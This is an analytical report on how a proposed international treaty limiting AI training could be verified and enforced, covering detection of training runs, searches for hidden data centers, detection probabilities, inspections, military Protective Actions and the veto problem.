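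These are excellent results, but from a small experiment. The model had 168 million parameters, less than a thousandth the size of many modern ones, and nobody tuned the disguises against the detector. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for simultaneous alarms on many chips, which a real training run should cause. A worse problem is that inspectors have to record the permitted work on the owner's chips. Kimpson found that an owner who corrupts this recording can blind the detector without any visible sign, and that testing the detector with known training doesn't always expose the fault.

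One power meter for a whole building would be much simpler than a sensor on every chip. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls regularly. Inference has no such regular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a method from sonar that follows the pattern even as its timing drifts. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

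They also tried eight ways of hiding the beat. Only one worked. It hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but over a whole day the meter still detected at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, this method also took 93% to 267% more computing to train an equally good model. So even when a meter misses a forbidden run, hiding it could make the run take two to four times as long, giving others more time to notice.

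But all the power data came from a simulation in which a single job took 90% of the building's AI power. The cheat who uses 10,000 chips for a month would need only a tenth of it. Other machinery whose power use has a similar rhythm can also cause false alarms. The MIRI draft permits small training runs, so detecting training doesn't prove a violation, and inspectors would have to compare the meter readings with the log.

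*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) distinguishes training from inference using readings that Nvidia chips already provide, without slowing the chips down. This method would be cheap to introduce, but the suspect controls the hardware that produces the readings.

Inspectors could also tap the network cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all data that passes between a cluster and the outside world, so that inspectors could later check declared jobs against them. An owner could still do hidden work inside the cluster, but would have trouble sending a model trained there out over the network unnoticed.

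### Limiting the links between chips

Inspectors could make large training runs impractical instead of watching for them. After each step of training a model with 100 billion parameters, chips may have to exchange a couple of hundred gigabytes of corrections, while a written answer to a user takes a few kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between them. Each group could still serve users, but the groups couldn't efficiently train one large model together. Inspectors would need to examine and guard the cables but wouldn't have to read any code.

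Slowing the links between groups of chips is one of the more attractive ideas, since it needs only small changes to existing equipment and reveals little. But a group of 128 H100s working alone would reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months, so inspectors would have to keep checking what each group does. Slow links are also becoming less of an obstacle to training. Ansari notes that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and that one such project synchronized its machines only once every 38 minutes.

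### Chips that vouch for their own work

The secret key in an H100, which could help to prove where the chip is, also supports a feature called confidential computing. The chip starts only with correctly signed software and can issue a signed report of what it has loaded. Cloud companies use this feature to assure customers that nobody is reading their data. A treaty agency could use similar reports as evidence that a chip ran only an approved program. But the feature wasn't designed to stop the chip's owner from attacking the hardware in a laboratory, and in March 2026 MIRI still doubted that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced government.

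The separate secure processor that Scher and Thiergart suggest for locating chips could also monitor their use. It would check the data going in and out, and could save snapshots of the chip's memory for inspectors to compare with the log. They thought in 2024 that a version for existing chips could be ready for use in under two years. Future chips might instead include a tamper-resistant meter that counts every operation. Today's chips have counters, but they are designed for debugging, and an owner can access them through the chip's own software.

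A government would also have to trust the manufacturer. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. They therefore prefer simpler devices outside the chip, which two rivals could build together in an older factory, perhaps within several months.

### Five years away, or more?

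In a 2025 report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues made a careful case for optimism. They concluded that governments can't yet verify compliance with rules for data centers, which a superintelligence treaty needs, but could after five years of serious effort. They found that governments could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology, although some would need large investments, and that research and policy work now could make later agreements cheaper and less threatening to security. They also found that rules for mobile AI devices, especially weapons, face political and technical barriers that may prevent agreement.

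They reached this conclusion on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty may also have to cover. In their scheme, confidential computing or network devices produce hashes of everything the chips do, and a neutral data center checks them. They admit that nobody knows how hard or expensive the network version would be at scale.

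Ansari was more pessimistic in his April 2026 taxonomy, finding that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least developed. The table gives his readiness ratings for the methods above.

| Method | What the owner must allow | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | Entry, perhaps interviews | Ready now |
| Power monitoring | Meters on the supply | Ready for rough estimates; identifying AI training needs some engineering |
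| Limits on links | Control of the cabling | Some engineering outside the chip; speculative inside it |
| Re-running training | Code, data and saved models, inside a neutral site | Needs research |
| Signed records | Approved software on every chip | Needs research before a treaty could rely on it |
| Guard processor | A sealed device beside every chip | Needs research |
| Meter inside the chip | New chips | Needs research |

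He estimates that the most important mechanisms would take six to eight years or more to develop and install. These are one author's ratings, drawn from published work, and he took the more conservative view whenever his sources disagreed. He wrote in April that no published study had measured how often power monitoring raises false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues have since measured this, but only in simulation.

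The two timetables differ less than they seem to. Ansari's is long mostly because replacing the world's chips takes years, and the Oxford scheme avoids this by attaching new devices to old chips or using features that some chips already have. If such devices work, five years looks possible, but nobody has tested them against a hostile government. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reported expert estimates for hardware checks in general that ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

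Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of evidence so that no single one has to be perfect. The layers are security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. If three layers each missed a violation 30% of the time, for unrelated reasons, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time. But the reasons may well be related, because one government would be trying to defeat all the layers at once. The paper, which has not been formally peer reviewed, offers a plausible answer to every obstacle it identifies, but it also says that cheats could probably get around the technical layers until much more research is done.

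### Who is building this?

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated in August 2026 that barely 50 people worldwide were working on technology to verify what a data center is being used for, and called that count optimistic. Most of the promising ideas had no working prototype. Test hardware is also expensive. One advanced AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack can cost over $3 million, and a good test cluster might cost tens of millions.

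Some hardware for checking how a data center is used now exists. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), by the engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot system, which combines network taps with re-running work on a rack of H200s. It also describes a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the safeguards on racks of H100 servers. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, which the field needs most. But the paper is a developer's account of its own work and a colleague's, and it gives no results.

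IFP recommends that the US government set up a consortium, shared test clusters and a contest in which teams win prizes for breaking mock agreements without getting caught. It also proposes a pilot data center whose work outsiders could verify. A good test cluster would cost tens of millions of dollars, far less than the data centers that inspectors would have to check.

Few people work in this field, so the reports are also less independent of one another than they appear. Baker worked on the RAND paper and the study of building-level power, Kulp worked on the RAND paper and the first single-chip test, and Scher worked on the Oxford report and the MIRI draft. Kimpson ran his experiment on a chip that Amodo hosts. These connections don't make the results wrong, but outsiders have hardly begun to check them.

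### What if running a model is the danger?

A limit on training works only if training is the step that makes AI more dangerous. A government with a capable model and 10,000 legally declared chips could use many copies of the model to invent training methods that need less compute, without doing a training run anywhere near 10^24 FLOP. If they succeeded, a run small enough to need no permission might then produce a model that the treaty was supposed to prevent. Even a perfect system for telling training from inference would detect no violation while this research was under way.

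The companies say AI is getting close to doing this kind of research. According to IFP, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research could be fully automated by 2028. In one Anthropic project, its models spent several days proposing and testing ideas on an open problem in AI safety and achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. Anthropic has also found that its models speed up the training of an AI model more than people do when both are given the same amount of time.

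These figures come from a company with an interest in the result, and the comparison covers only two researchers working on one problem. Success at tasks with a clear score may not carry over to choosing which research is worth doing. It is also unclear whether the help has sped up AI progress overall. Anthropic's measurements show a steeper trend for its recent Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no speed-up as of August 2026. METR, which tests AI models, has a simple forecast in which AI does over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, several years after the companies' date. Any of these dates could come before inspectors get their equipment working.

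The technical distinction between training and inference is also becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a common kind of post-training, a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which is inference, before the developer adjusts its parameters. Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer. Ansari found almost no research on how governments could control inference.

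Monitoring inference would mean checking which model is running and what people are using it for. Re-running a sample of requests could confirm that a data center runs only models that have passed agreed safety tests. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design that could help keep those models from leaking. It says builders could start now with proven technology, though the fixed software and limited connections would make the sites unsuitable for most customers.

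Finding out what people use a model for is harder. Inspectors could run software that scans requests for signs of AI research, as companies already do for other kinds of misuse. IFP mentions a more discreet version, in which a trusted AI system reads the sensitive material, reports only whether the owner broke the agreement, and then has its memory wiped. Both sides would first have to agree on an AI system they trusted. That system would also have to judge ambiguous cases, because a request to speed up mathematical code might come from a game designer, a weather forecaster or somebody building a forbidden model. The monitoring would not cover the free models that people already run on clusters too small to need registering under the treaty.

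## How likely is a hidden project to be found in time?

A government that wanted to cheat on a superintelligence treaty might let inspectors into its declared data centers and do the forbidden work at a secret site. Whether other countries would find the site in time depends on how big it is, how many people know about it and how long the work takes. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide, but one with 10,000 or 20,000, enough for a very large training run, might stay secret if the government tried hard enough to conceal it. Researchers have published very few estimates of the chances of detection, all of them rough.

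### How big would a hidden project be?

Suppose the defector wants to do a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the MIRI draft's limit. Nobody knows whether that would be enough for a superintelligence. It falls within the range of limits that treaty designers have proposed, which runs from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP in the comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*. If the defector allows six months, or 1.58 × 10^7 seconds, and gets 40% of the chips' top speed, the calculation is:

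989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 1.58 × 10^7 ≈ 6.2 × 10^21 operations per chip

10^26 ÷ (6.2 × 10^21) ≈ 16,000 chips

These chips would have cost about $500 million in 2025. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other overheads, the site needs about 22 megawatts. A run just over the MIRI draft's limit would need only about 160 chips and less than a quarter of a megawatt.

Newer chips do more work per watt, with an improvement of about 1.6-fold a year according to Scher and Thiergart. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data center by computing capacity, has 1.11 million H100-equivalents and draws 946 megawatts before cooling, or 0.85 kilowatts each, according to Epoch AI. At that efficiency, the computers for the hidden run would draw about 14 megawatts. But a defector that hid its chips before the treaty would have only old ones unless it could smuggle in replacements. It would gain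 more from better algorithms. If they kept improving at the historical rate of threefold a year, the same capability would take about 1,800 H100s and 2.5 megawatts after two years.

A hidden 22-megawatt project would be a large user of electricity, but not an unusual one. That is enough power for around 20,000 American homes, and about 2% of what Colossus 2 uses. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, which is probably too low because it misses many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves. The United States also has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, with an average capacity of 75 megawatts.

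### Where would the clues come from?

Missing chips are a weak clue at this scale. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, about sixty times what the hidden run needs. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. The buildings Epoch has located house only 15% of the chips, although it has looked only for large sites.

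Satellites can search for a hidden data center without anyone's permission. Epoch AI identifies AI data centers by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations, and cooling is probably the best sign. Ten thousand H100s fit in a building about 45 meters on each side. But they need cooling towers, which few buildings that small have. A thousand need only the kind of air-cooled chillers that hospitals and supermarkets use, and a hundred fit in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

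Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. Their evidence is a single experiment with public images, in which a classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the owners of the data centers in the experiment weren't trying to hide them. With deliberate concealment, they say, hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents "cannot be ruled out". 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports Epoch's warning that it may miss many American sites below 100 megawatts, even when nobody is hiding them.

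Thermal imaging is more controversial. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, call infrared imaging "particularly promising" because AI chips give off so much heat. Scher and Thiergart answer that ordinary data centers give off heat too, and that a government could fairly easily hide the features that distinguish an AI site. In 2024 they cited an estimate that over 80% of the electricity in data centers went to work other than AI, so a data center detected by its heat would usually turn out not to be an AI site.

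Electricity records have a similar weakness. A data center uses about the same amount of power day and night, unlike an office or a shop, but so do cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories. The records also belong to utilities that answer to the suspect government.

Purchases can be more revealing because foreign companies make some of the equipment and have less reason to lie about it. Baker and colleagues suggest using the records of companies that supply data centers, which need many specialized components besides chips. Wasil and colleagues also suggest using customs data. These methods work best while the defector is still building. They would find little if the defector had bought all its equipment before the treaty or could make it at home.

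Tracking researchers is another old way to gather intelligence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. This clue would be much less useful under the MIRI draft, which restricts AI research, because a great many people would stop publishing at once. Intelligence agencies would instead have to track where the experts went to work. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only the two that Scher co-wrote include monitoring researchers' employment.

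Intercepted communications should help most against a project that uses several sites. Splitting 16,000 chips among four buildings would bring each building's power draw below 10 megawatts, but the buildings would have to exchange large amounts of data. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that inspectors who found one site might be able to trace its network connections to the others. It concludes that the available methods together make it "highly unlikely" that such an operation could stay secret, though MIRI is defending its own treaty. Interception is much harder when a project keeps all its chips in one building with few outside links.

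The remaining way to find a hidden project is through people who know about it. If 100 people know and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of informing in a given month, the chance that at least one does so is about 5% a month. With 20 people, it is about 1%. These numbers are invented, but the chance of exposure rises with the number of people who know, so a cheat would want a small staff. AI that can do much of the research would make that more practical.

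Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make technical intelligence cheap but fill it with disinformation and noise, so human sources will matter more. The CIA has an interest in that conclusion, but the nuclear cases support it, since defectors, exiles and spies supplied many of the first tips.

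### Chips or buildings?

Scher and Thiergart doubt that searching for secret data centers can be a treaty's main safeguard. They worry about chips scattered across sites of around 5,000 each. Such a site would draw only about 6 megawatts, and they think a government that already had the chips could probably hide it. They would rather track chips from the factory and use the search for buildings as a supplement.

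Koopmanschap and Barten agree that small sites are hard to find, but they are more pessimistic. Monitoring a chip works only if somebody knows the chip exists. They expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of a treaty to fail as the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls.

Both arguments can be right. Tracking new chips would stop a government from building a hidden stock after it joins the treaty, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if tracking worked perfectly, a search would be necessary only when a country joins. The danger is then greatest just before the treaty starts, when a government that expects it can set chips aside, so intelligence agencies would have to start looking before the negotiations finished.

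The weight each source deserves is still a matter of judgment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, including a group for finding covert projects, and ranks them by what it calls an informal assessment of their costs and benefits. Nobody has published a test in which one team hides a large AI cluster and another tries to find it.

### What are the chances over a year?

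The most specific published estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose *Plan A* (2026) is a scenario in which the United States and China jointly control AI chips and delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group thinks the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, mainly because most of them are in enormous data centers and sales records would lead to the rest. It calculates that a country that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them.

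The blogger behind Astral Codex Ten wrote part of *Plan A*, so his account isn't an outside review. In a follow-up to *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) says his co-authors had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

A country that hid 1.5% of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that existed in January 2026 would have 225,000, enough to do the 10^26 run in about two weeks. Building a superintelligence could still take a decade, because a single run might not produce one. The country might need years of experiments first, with far fewer chips than the leading companies had used before the treaty. Better algorithms could shorten that time a great deal.

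None of this gives the probability of catching the project. One way to think about it is to suppose that other countries have the same chance, p, of finding it in each month. The formula for sampling a data center's log then also gives their chance of finding it within n months:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Time the project has been running | Chance of detection at 5% a month | Chance of detection at 10% a month |
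|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 14% | 27% |
| 6 months | 26% | 47% |
| 1 year | 46% | 72% |
| 3 years | 84% | 98% |

If a hidden project has a modest chance of being found each month, a government that needs several years to finish it runs a serious risk of being caught, while one that needs six months runs a much smaller risk.

The formula assumes that the months are independent, but a project that escaped notice in March because its building looks like a warehouse will probably escape in April for the same reason. Suppose half of all hidden projects are careless, with a 9% chance of detection each month, and half are careful, with a 1% chance. The average in the first month is still 5%, but searchers would find only 40% of the projects within a year instead of 46%, and 64% within three years instead of 84%. The projects that stay hidden are mostly the careful ones. A long period without a detection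 is therefore weaker evidence of compliance than the table suggests, as Iraq's decade of secret nuclear work showed.

The risk of detection also changes as the work proceeds. Construction trucks and large equipment orders may reveal a project in its first months, while a finished site can run with few outward signs. A strange electricity bill is weak evidence alone, but stronger if an engineer has also disappeared from her university and a satellite has photographed new cooling units nearby. Because such clues can accumulate, a search that combines them should do better in its second year than in its first, provided the agencies that hold them share them.

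### How many alarms would be false?

Searching harder also produces more mistakes. Imagine that intelligence agencies have a list of 1,000 suspicious sites, of which 20 (2%) really house forbidden projects. Their test flags 90% of the guilty sites but also 5% of the innocent ones:

| | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites on the list | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Sites the test flags | 18 | 49 | 67 |

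Only 18 of the 67 flagged sites, or 27%, contain a hidden project, so a government that bombed a site on this evidence would be wrong nearly three times out of four. The test is still useful, since a flagged site is more than thirteen times as likely to contain a project as an average site on the list. Most flags are false alarms because nearly all the sites on the list have no hidden project.

In practice, the share of sites violating the treaty might be much smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough power for about 100 H100s. If one site in 10,000 were violating the treaty, the same test would flag about 500 compliant sites and probably the violating one.

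A challenge inspection would help because inspectors would go inside the site. Suppose they recognize forbidden work at 80% of the guilty sites they visit and wrongly report it at 1% of the innocent ones. Of the 67 flagged sites, they would report about 14 guilty sites and, on average, half an innocent one. A flagged site that they reported would have about a 97% chance of being guilty. A flagged site that passed inspection would still have a 7% chance of being guilty, because a host might move or disguise the evidence before the inspectors got in.

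The improvement depends on the inspection's errors being different from those of the first test. Inspectors who go inside a hot building can see that it is a bakery, but they would repeat the original error if they only measured its heat again from the parking lot. Sixty-seven is also a large number of inspections to request, given that no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. Governments would probably use other intelligence to shorten the list, which would remove some guilty sites.

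### Is there enough time?

A defector's breakout time is the time between its first detectable violation and the forbidden result. Finding a hidden project helps only if enough of this time remains to stop it. Suppose a project needs six months to install its chips and six more to train the model, and other governments need four months to agree on a response and carry it out. They then have to find the project within the first eight months. If they have a 5% chance of finding it each month, their chance of finding it in time is 34%, compared with 46% for finding it at some point during the year. With a 10% monthly chance, these figures rise to 57% and 72%.

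Discovering a hidden project is much less useful once training has finished. Other governments could still destroy the chips, but the defector may already have copied the model's parameters elsewhere.

A government that breaks out openly doesn't need to hide anything, so its breakout time depends mostly on how many chips it can seize. At 40% of top speed:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
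|---|---|
| 16,000 | 6 months |
| 100,000 | 29 days |
| 1.1 million, as in Colossus 2 | Under 3 days |

Other countries would know about the violation at once because the government would have to expel the inspectors, but they would have a month or less to stop the run. The owner would need longer than the time given in the table if it had to restore network links that inspectors had removed or hadn't prepared the code and data in advance. One run might also be only the start of the work, as with a hidden project.

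The MIRI draft would gather chips in monitored data centers so that people can keep using existing AI. This would also keep the chips ready for any government that decides to take them over. The draft allows inspectors to have chips switched off when they can't verify what the chips are doing, but the owner could switch them back on after the inspectors had left.

Destroying the chips would make breakout take much longer. The defector would have to make or smuggle in new ones and build data centers to house them, and Epoch finds that data centers come into use in stages over months or years. The 2015 deal with Iran gained time in a similar way, by removing centrifuges and enriched uranium. But it let Iran keep enriching uranium on a smaller scale, whereas a treaty that destroyed most of the world's AI chips would end most of the legal uses of AI that the MIRI draft is meant to protect.

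## What could the other parties do once a violation is found?

Catching a defector early is useful only if somebody then stops it. The American strategist Fred Iklé made a similar point about a proposed nuclear test ban in "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961). Governments were debating how to detect secret tests, and he thought they were neglecting what would happen next. A government that considers cheating also asks whether it can discourage, get around or put up with the other side's reaction. If it can, even a very good chance of getting caught won't deter it.

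Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, divided the possible consequences of a violation into four: the reaction of world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military steps that restore the situation to what it would have been without the agreement, and steps that go further. He expected little of world opinion because "memory is so short". Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, explains that Iklé thought sanctions would affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and that the injured country would find it hard to keep sanctions up because it would have other business with the violator.

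Restoring the military balance isn't much of a deterrent either, because a country that cheats gets ahead if it isn't caught and only loses that lead if it is. Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He concluded that governments had to show they would go beyond restoring the balance, by spending more on defense and risking an arms race.

That advice is hard to apply to superintelligence. Restoring the balance would mean resuming the race the treaty was supposed to stop, and going further would mean racing harder. Punishing the defector after it had succeeded might also be pointless, so the other members would have to stop the project itself.

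### From a question to a penalty

Under the MIRI draft, a member that suspects a violation first writes to the suspect and informs the Executive Council and the head of the technical agency. The suspect has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation, and Scher and colleagues think even five may be too long.

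If the explanation is unconvincing, the accuser can ask the Council for a challenge inspection. Once the Council approves, the host has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, other members may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. A search could stop someone from driving away with a server, but not from sending a model's parameters out over a cable.

A country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year. This limit would protect it from harassment, but would also slow inspectors' progress through a list of suspicious sites. If the 67 flagged sites in the earlier example were all in one country, visiting them would take more than three years. A government could exploit the limit by making innocent buildings look suspicious. Inspectors would also need the government's approval, which gives it another chance to obstruct, although the technical agency would help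 prepare lists of acceptable people in advance.

The shortest route from a complaint to an inspection takes about six days, plus the Council's deliberations, for which the draft sets no deadline. Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough that members will wait for a ruling before they use force. Six days would be much faster than the six years inspectors spent asking Iran about traces of uranium. But a government that seized a data center the size of Colossus 2 could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in less than three days.

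If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, restrict the country's AI work, require it to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. Taking hardware fits the offense best, because it removes the means of repeating the violation. But the Council has no police, so a violator would have to hand over its chips voluntarily or other countries would have to take or destroy them.

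### Sabotage and strikes

The draft calls its harshest measures Protective Actions. They include launching cyberattacks on a project, seizing its chips and bombing its hardware. A member may take them against any state or group, inside or outside the treaty, without the Council's permission. It must have credible evidence that the target is working, or is about to work, towards superintelligence in violation of the treaty's limits.

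An attack must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, the member should first try measures such as trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may not use the threat as an excuse to take territory or overthrow a government. As soon as security permits, it must publish what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop. The attack must end once the treaty's agency certifies that the work has stopped, once the target has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the chips, or once the attacker decides the danger has passed.

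Members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions. Read literally, this binds even a member whose own data center has just been bombed. It is hard to imagine a government keeping that promise, and the government could always argue that the attack didn't meet the conditions. The Council reviews each action afterwards and can penalize an attacker that went too far.

Most arms control agreements leave the threat of force unstated. Scher and colleagues put it in writing because they think the treaty depends on it, and because written rules can restrain its use. Those are reasonable arguments, but a government looking for a pretext to use force could also cite the text.

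They cite as precedents the airstrikes on Iran in 2025, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and Stuxnet, malicious software that the United States and Israel reportedly used to wreck many of Iran's centrifuges around 2010. They stress that a precedent shows only that governments can do something, not that it works. Iran kept adding centrifuges after Stuxnet, and neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

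### Leaving the treaty

The draft copies the Non-Proliferation Treaty's condition for withdrawal but requires twelve months' notice instead of three. *Dealing Preventively with NPT Withdrawal*, from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, notes that only North Korea has left the older treaty, but the center worries that others could follow.

During the twelve months, the departing state has to help the others confirm that it won't be able to build dangerous AI. It must send its covered chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to a place the Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues found nothing as strict in earlier treaties. After leaving, the state would still be subject to Protective Actions if it worked towards superintelligence.

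A country could therefore leave the organization but not escape its main prohibition. If the United States followed the rules, it would have to give up Colossus 2 and nearly every other large AI data center on its territory, which no president is likely to do. A government that wanted to race wouldn't give a year's warning. The clause seems most useful for a smaller country that objects to the inspections or the cost and doesn't need large clusters.

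### A small state outside the treaty

Suppose a small country that never joined the treaty owns 2,000 H100-equivalents and starts a forbidden project. Treaty members already refuse to sell it AI chips, but it keeps the ones it has. Running at 40% of top speed, those chips could finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days, while one of 10^26 would take four years. The country could therefore still exceed the treaty's limit, but the sales ban would slow much larger runs. If algorithms kept improving threefold annually, the ban would slow them for only a few years. After two years of such progress, the same chips could match the larger run's capability in about five months.

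Members could ask for an explanation and a visit, though a country outside the treaty has no duty to grant either. They could then impose sanctions. If the United States and China acted together, few small countries could replace both as trading partners. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States, said sanctions played an important part in North Korea's decisions in the 1990s. The Security Council had not yet imposed any over the nuclear programme, so North Korea was presumably responding to the threat of sanctions.

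Other countries might not help. Roberts observed in 2001 that Middle Eastern governments cared little about North Korea's violations, and East Asian governments cared little about Iraq's, because distant cheating didn't threaten them. If Scher and his co-authors are right, a superintelligence would threaten everybody, so a coalition should be easier to assemble, but governments would first have to believe in the danger. An appeal to the Security Council could fail even with American and Chinese support, because Russia, Britain and France also have vetoes. *Vetoes and the UN Charter* (2022) notes that the threat of a veto is often enough to stop a resolution.

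If sanctions failed, members could attack. They would have to know where the chips were, and 2,000 H100s would draw only about 3 megawatts, well below the size that satellites find reliably. A successful strike could still set the project back a long way, because cutting off the supply would make the destroyed chips harder to replace. The draft's measures work best together in this case, but the two strongest countries can also most easily use force here against a weak one that has no vote.

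### When the suspect is the United States or China

Because the Council would act only by consensus, the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own sites, a finding against itself and any penalty. Either could also use its veto to protect a friendly country, much as Russia protected Syria. Adding members would make enforcement harder, since each would get a veto.

The consensus rule also protects an attacker. Either the United States or China could bomb one of the other's data centers without the Council's approval and then veto a finding that the attack was excessive.

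Each country would still have its own intelligence, data from the technical agency, and inspectors in the other's declared data centers. It would know much less about hidden sites, which are the main reason for challenge inspections.

An accuser also has to convince others. Iklé wanted evidence that would "impress the public as authoritative and impartial", and American evidence has often failed that test. Roberts recalls that many allies doubted the Reagan administration's claims about Soviet chemical and biological weapons in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan. Critics were also not convinced that a pharmaceutical plant the United States bombed in Sudan had made weapons. American officials would have at least as much trouble persuading neutral countries that China had carried out a training run if it left no physical trace.

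After that, the accuser could retaliate or leave the treaty. One example is the INF Treaty, a 1987 nuclear treaty that banned American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range. According to Russia Matters, the US State Department declared Russia in violation every year from 2014 to 2017 over a new cruise missile. The United States left the treaty in 2019, which freed it to restore the balance, in Iklé's terms, but Russia kept the missile. In 2025, Russia announced that it would no longer abide by the treaty.

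Leaving a superintelligence treaty would be more dangerous, and the draft's withdrawal rules would hurt the accuser. It would stay bound for another year and lose its own large clusters while the violator carried on. The accuser would more likely rely on the general law of treaties, which lets a country suspend its obligations when the other side has seriously broken an agreement. Both countries would then be racing to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

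Agreements can last without a court or police force to enforce them. Washington and Moscow signed eight nuclear arms agreements between the early 1970s and 2010, and each side relied heavily on its own satellites to check the other's compliance. UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019) puts most weight on the parties' commitment to arms control as a way to address their security concerns. An American-Chinese treaty would similarly last as long as both governments thought it served them better than a race.

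### Could a different design get around the veto?

Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's inspections when North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, called the response to violations the weakest link in efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons (*Safeguards Noncompliance*, 2010). Several changes to the MIRI draft could strengthen the response to violations, though all have drawbacks.

The simplest option is to let inspections go ahead unless enough members vote against them, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. On a council of two, the United States and China could then inspect each other at will, up to the annual limit. The sister draft on the *If Anyone Builds It* website has a council of fifteen and requires a majority, so an accuser needs eight votes if everyone takes part. Under the Convention's rule, blocking an inspection would take twelve votes, so four members could secure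 one by declining to vote against it. The drawback is that each country would have to open secret military sites to its main rival. The host could still refuse to let inspectors in, but everyone would know it had refused.

That refusal could trigger a penalty agreed in advance. After the exposure of secret nuclear work in North Korea and Iran, Goldschmidt (2006), in *The Urgent Need to Strengthen the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, proposed a standing Security Council resolution that would apply automatically to any country the IAEA found in non-compliance. Goldschmidt (2008) added a model agreement that would temporarily give inspectors wider powers in such a country. For Iran, Goldschmidt (2010) wanted strong sanctions to start without another vote if Iran made highly enriched uranium, separated plutonium or gave notice of leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He admitted that this had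 no precedent.

If such a rule had been in force in April 2021, Iran's enrichment to 60% would have brought UN sanctions back immediately. Instead, they returned through snapback in September 2025, almost four and a half years later. This comparison slightly overstates the rule's benefit, because the 2015 deal would probably have replaced any earlier resolution.

Somebody also has to decide that the trigger has occurred. *Inspections and Their Enforcement* calls the controls that the Security Council imposed on Serbia and Iraq "paper tigers" because the resolutions neither named anyone to judge violations nor provided an automatic response. A refused inspection would make a good trigger because nobody needs secret intelligence to confirm it, while "working towards superintelligence" would make a bad one.

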